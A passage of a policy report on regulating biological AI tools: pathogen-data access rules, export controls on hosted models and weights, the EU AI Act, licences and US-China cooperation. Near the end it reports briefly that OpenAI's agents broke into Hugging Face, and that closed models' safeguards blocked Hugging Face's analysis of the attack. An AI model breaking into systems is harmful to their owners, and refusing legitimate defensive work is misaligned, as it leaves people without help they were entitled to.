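Bloomfield and colleagues try to address these complaints in their proposal. They want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write clear rules that leave little to local judgement. Scientists would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal to a neutral body. Congress would pay for a shared secure system, and user fees could support it later. The rules would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. If Congress were slow to act, the NIH could start with rules for the scientists it funds.

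Even supporters of open code and weights might see a benefit in the proposal, because a few restrictions on new virus data could allow more openness everywhere else. Developers would have less reason to keep a model closed if the data needed to make an open model dangerous were hard to get. The restrictions would work only if other countries with major biology laboratories adopted similar rules, because one unrestricted database abroad could supply the same data to everyone.

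## How laws treat accounts, weights and code

A government can regulate a hosted model fairly easily, because the company that runs it can refuse a user or shut the service down the same day. The government can also set conditions that a developer must meet before publishing weights, but it can do little about copies that people have already downloaded. Published code has the strongest legal protection of the three, at least in the United States.

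As of December 2026, no general law in the United States or the European Union requires developers of biological AI tools to check their users or keep the weights private. Existing rules mostly deal with other things, such as very large language models, hacking, trade with particular countries and orders for synthetic DNA.

### Duties to check users

The law requires banks to check customers before opening accounts for them, but it usually doesn't require AI developers to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic vet biologists voluntarily and could loosen their checks at any time. Sanctions law forbids American companies to serve certain named people and organisations, but it doesn't oblige them to verify every user's identity.

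The United States came closest to a general duty in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that cloud computing companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models. The rule would have covered people who rent computers, not chatbot users. Commerce never finalised it, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

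China's 2023 rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number, before letting them publish anything. These checks are mainly meant to control what people post, not to decide who should get detailed help with virology.

Some researchers want governments to treat biology separately. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes a RAND report that proposes nine measures. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, favours tiered access to the data most open to misuse. Guerra also told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which leaves some time to set up such a system.

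Congress could require tiered access, or agencies could make it a condition of research grants, as the government did for DNA orders in November. Grant conditions would need no new law and would cover many of the university groups that build biological tools, but they would have the same gaps as the DNA rules.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export controls are another way to make a company check its users. Cremean (2026) defines them as federal regulations on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. NCUSCR, an American nonprofit focused on relations with China, says this was the first time the government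 treated a leading model itself, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Commerce had the authority. Under the export regulations, a company exports a technology if it sends it abroad or "releases" the technology or its source code to a foreign person inside the country. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, design or code.

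Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a chatbot.

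A different theory would treat each answer, rather than the model, as the export. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that leading models can probably already produce technical information that export law controls. This theory suits biology better, since people worry about particular answers rather than general access. But the rules were written for a known sender passing fixed information to a known recipient. A company would have to recognise a controlled answer as the model produced it and know the reader's nationality. Commerce's letter also didn't mention individual answers.

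A company sued over the order on 23 June. A week later, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after a security review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The episode showed that the government can stop a hosted service almost immediately, whether or not a court would later find the order lawful.

### American policy on weights since 2024

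The law is clearer about weights, because anyone who receives a model's weights has the technology itself. But American policy has never required permission to publish them.

The 2023 executive order on AI required developers only to report information. It set a special reporting threshold of 10²³ calculations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In 2024, Halstead found only three known models above that threshold. In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them.

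In January 2025, the Biden administration published an export rule on chips and model weights. It would have required companies to get a licence before sending a closed model's weights abroad if its training had used more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. A company could therefore have been barred from sending its weights to a single foreign laboratory but free to post them publicly. The largest open-weight models of the time were below the threshold, so the exemption had little immediate effect, but it would have mattered more as those models grew.

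The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, saying it stifled American innovation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models but left release decisions to developers. The plan also called for tighter DNA screening and for testing leading models for biological and other security risks. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order issued the same day as the plan, aimed to spread American AI around the world.

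Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, is the main federal policy on new models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. The order doesn't mention biology. It also says that its section on new models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of their "development, publication, release, or distribution".

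In August the White House showed companies a framework for these reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), which relays American news reports, adds that the government might still review an open-weight model later if its abilities increased sharply. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that a White House list of 15 critical technologies that month also omitted open-weight AI.

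People disagree about how voluntary the system is for closed models. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new models, though a White House official said the government doesn't approve releases. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

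California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents. The law covers both open and closed models, but only those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers don't need the state's approval to release a model.

An American university can therefore publish the weights of a biological tool without asking the federal government. Federal policy also puts more pressure on closed models than on open ones, although closed models are the ones their developers can still correct, monitor or withdraw. That makes some sense as a way to stay ahead of foreign competitors and sell American technology abroad, but much less as a way to prevent biological misuse.

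### The European exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on everyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, but exempts open-source developers from some of them. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence limited to research or noncommercial use doesn't qualify.

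| Duty under the Act | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

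The first two columns cover models without systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The preamble lists lower barriers to biological weapons as one example. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also apply the label to models below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk lose the exemption, so a company that wants to publish a very capable model has to assess the risk of biological misuse, as the developer of a closed one does.

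The Act doesn't forbid publishing such a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would have little effect once the weights are public, so the Act depends on developers doing the assessment properly before they publish.

### Why biological tools fall outside

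Most biological AI tools fall outside the Act for other reasons. Halstead explains that a tool which does one biological task is not general-purpose. It isn't "high-risk" either, because that category depends on the developer's intended use, and developers don't publish protein models for making weapons. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research.

Even if the law classed these tools as general-purpose, nearly all of them would fall below the threshold for systemic risk. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of calculations used in training is to multiply the number of weights by the number of pieces of training data, then by six. The largest Evo 2 model, one of the largest biological models published, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. That gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a fifth of the European threshold. A tool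 that trains in a day on one chip uses less than about 10²⁰ calculations, or a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

Lawmakers could set a lower computing-power threshold for biological models, as the 2023 American order did. But Halstead doubts that computing power is a good measure of how dangerous biological tools are, because the tools differ so widely. A small model trained on unusual laboratory data could be riskier than a huge one trained on harmless proteins, and a threshold low enough to cover the small model would also cover many harmless ones. A law could instead refer to what a tool can do, or to the data behind it, as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels do.

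Halstead expects developers to combine language models with biological tools. The Act would cover the combined system as a general-purpose model, so one gap may close without a change in the law. The Act would still not cover a separate tool that somebody downloads and connects to a coding agent.

### Code, published information and free speech

American export rules generally stop applying to software once its developer publishes it without limits on further sharing. The essay in the Harvard Law Review traces this exception to the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

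If the government brought back export controls on weights, the exception for publication would give developers an incentive to release weights openly instead of vetting users. Suppose the controls covered Heron, the imaginary protein-binding predictor. If its makers vetted each applicant and forbade sharing, the weights would not count as public, and the makers might need a licence to send them to a scientist in Brazil. They might not need one if they posted the weights for anyone to download. To encourage managed access, a government would have to exempt it explicitly or narrow the exception.

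A 2020 rule sets a precedent for narrowing the exemption for published material. It keeps certain computer files for making guns under export control even after somebody posts them online, if a machine can use them directly to produce the weapon's main parts. Model weights resemble these files in one way, since a computer can run them without anyone understanding them. But unlike a gun file, which has a single purpose, a protein model has thousands of legitimate uses.

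Courts have also protected code directly. In *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was speech and that the government's licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what code does if it isn't trying to suppress what the code expresses.

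Courts have not settled whether weights share this protection. Supporters can argue that a scientist who publishes weights is communicating a research result, and that other scientists study weights to learn how models work. Opponents can argue that nobody writes weights or reads them as a message, and that their main purpose is to make a computer do something. The second argument seems stronger for weights than for source code, but even a court that accepted the first argument could follow *Corley* and allow limits on what a model does. A narrow rule about a few tools with demonstrated dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than a general ban on open weights, and probably also easier than a ban on publishing the code or the paper.

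### What governments can do after publication

An August article in Tech Policy Press argues that the American safety reviews should cover open-weight models, and that the reviews will achieve little unless the government can ban a model that fails. It then discusses the usual objection, that copies spread worldwide within minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

Export lawyers have looked for an option between a ban and doing nothing. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a September analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if they are applied only at the right chokepoints, where people still depend on something a government can restrict.

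Computing power is an obvious target for regulation because a laboratory needs thousands of advanced chips to train the next large model, whatever it does with the weights afterwards. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that new American limits cover some advanced computing outside China. The limits could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November, until 2027 and lengthen Moonshot's gap between releases from six months to a year or more. If so, they will have delayed open-weight models more than any rule about weights has. The limits don't affect models that are already public, and they barely affect biological tools that train on a handful of chips.

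Governments can also regulate the cloud companies through which most people use the largest open-weight models. A September essay in Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported a similar appeal from the Business Software Alliance, which says open-weight models lower costs across many industries. Rules for hosts would not cover small biological tools that a scientist can run on a single machine.

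Governments can also restrict the developer. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Listing a Chinese laboratory would make it harder for the laboratory to buy chips and software, but would not stop Americans from downloading its weights. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid Americans from having any dealings with a laboratory. However, the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that published weights qualify.

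Export controls have a more basic limit because they concern foreigners. Another article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every user, but would do little about misuse at home. Governments depend on criminal law and physical safeguards such as DNA screening against domestic attackers. Criminal law already forbids developing biological weapons, whatever software is used.

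### What a licence can still do

A developer can publish weights under a licence that forbids weapons work, requires users to keep the safeguards, or bans resale. Some of these conditions still have a little effect after publication. Companies with lawyers and reputations generally comply, and a cloud company that hosts the model has a reason to remove a customer who breaks the terms, because it can be sued.

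The developer has much less power over strangers who have the weights. To enforce a licence, it has to find the violation, identify the violator and sue in a country whose courts will help. Someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to any terms. The developer could then rely on copyright, but it is unclear whether copyright covers weights, because a training program produces them rather than a person.

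Many popular licences also prevent developers from withdrawing permission later. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is perpetual and irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its few conditions. If OpenAI discovered a biological danger, people could still lawfully keep using the version they have. A developer who expects to need to withdraw permission would have to choose a licence that can be terminated, and would risk losing the European exemption.

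Given these limits, a licence can reasonably support managed access, where the developer knows who signed it. For weights that anyone can download, a licence mainly gives hosting companies and websites clear grounds to remove versions that someone has stripped of safeguards.

### China's open-weight laboratories and export rules

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so American and European rules on release can't determine what people can download. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes a Z.ai executive who said in 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models. Uren expected this to change as the models became more dangerous, and predicted in July that both governments would restrict them.

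On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI and five in biomedicine, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad.

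The draft would place few limits on open weights. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that it would restrict AI models with more than 2 trillion weights. Models that are already open would be exempt, and developers who publish later ones would get automatic licences. Biological tools are far below the 2 trillion limit, since even the largest Evo 2 model has a fiftieth as many weights. The government would learn of each release through the automatic licences but would not review its safety, and officials could later make approval harder to get.

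In Xinhua's interview *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry said that a Chinese company would not be exporting a restricted model if it let foreigners use it through an API or an app, but would be if it installed the model abroad. The Harvard essay prefers a similar reading of American law, but the US Commerce Department told Anthropic the reverse in June. The ministry also plans to ban the export of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes, on grounds of national biosecurity and public health. In a public health emergency, the restricted technologies would get automatic licences, but the banned ones would not.

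China's draft ranks its controls by strictness more sensibly for biology. It would not regulate hosted access, would require registration of the largest published models, and would ban the export of some pathogen technology outright. Its effect on misuse depends on the final text and on whether officials ever refuse a licence.

The United States has acted against Chinese AI mostly as a customer and a competitor. In July, officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale and threatened sanctions. In October, the government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the protest from China's commerce ministry. The order protects government data but doesn't change what private individuals, in America or elsewhere, can download.

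Uren opposes a complete ban on foreign open-weight models because American companies have good uses for them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own computers instead. Biologists could make the same argument when closed models refuse their requests.

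### Proposals for American and Chinese cooperation

Neither the US nor China gains if a third party uses a downloaded model to start an epidemic. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that this shared interest could survive their wider rivalry. The natural forum for cooperation would be the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, but it has no inspection system and very little money, and it was designed on the assumption that states build the weapons.

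Goldsmith therefore suggests more practical steps. The United States would build an intelligence capability to watch public and hidden online forums for people working together on harmful biological models, and would be willing to exchange warnings with China. Allied countries would agree on common standards for screening private laboratories that could produce dangerous agents, and would invite China to join. Monitoring could catch a group that recruits or asks for help online, but would probably miss someone who downloads a model and works alone. The laboratory standards look more useful for that reason, and they don't require either country to give up open models.

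The existing China-US dialogue on AI could be a starting point. In its October protest, the Chinese ministry asked Washington to make good use of that dialogue, and in its interview about the export list it called for joint work on the spread of AI technology and loss of control over it. Such statements are easy to make, and the ministry was objecting to American sanctions at the time. An early test could be whether the two governments agree on what a developer should check for before publishing a biologically capable model, since Z.AI already publishes a risk framework and American companies run similar tests.

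A July essay in Lawfare criticises a common American argument against domestic rules, that China won't regulate and so any US restraint would give it the lead. China's draft list slightly weakens that argument, because China has now proposed limits of its own. But rules in these two countries alone wouldn't be enough, because many other countries have research groups that build and publish biological AI tools.
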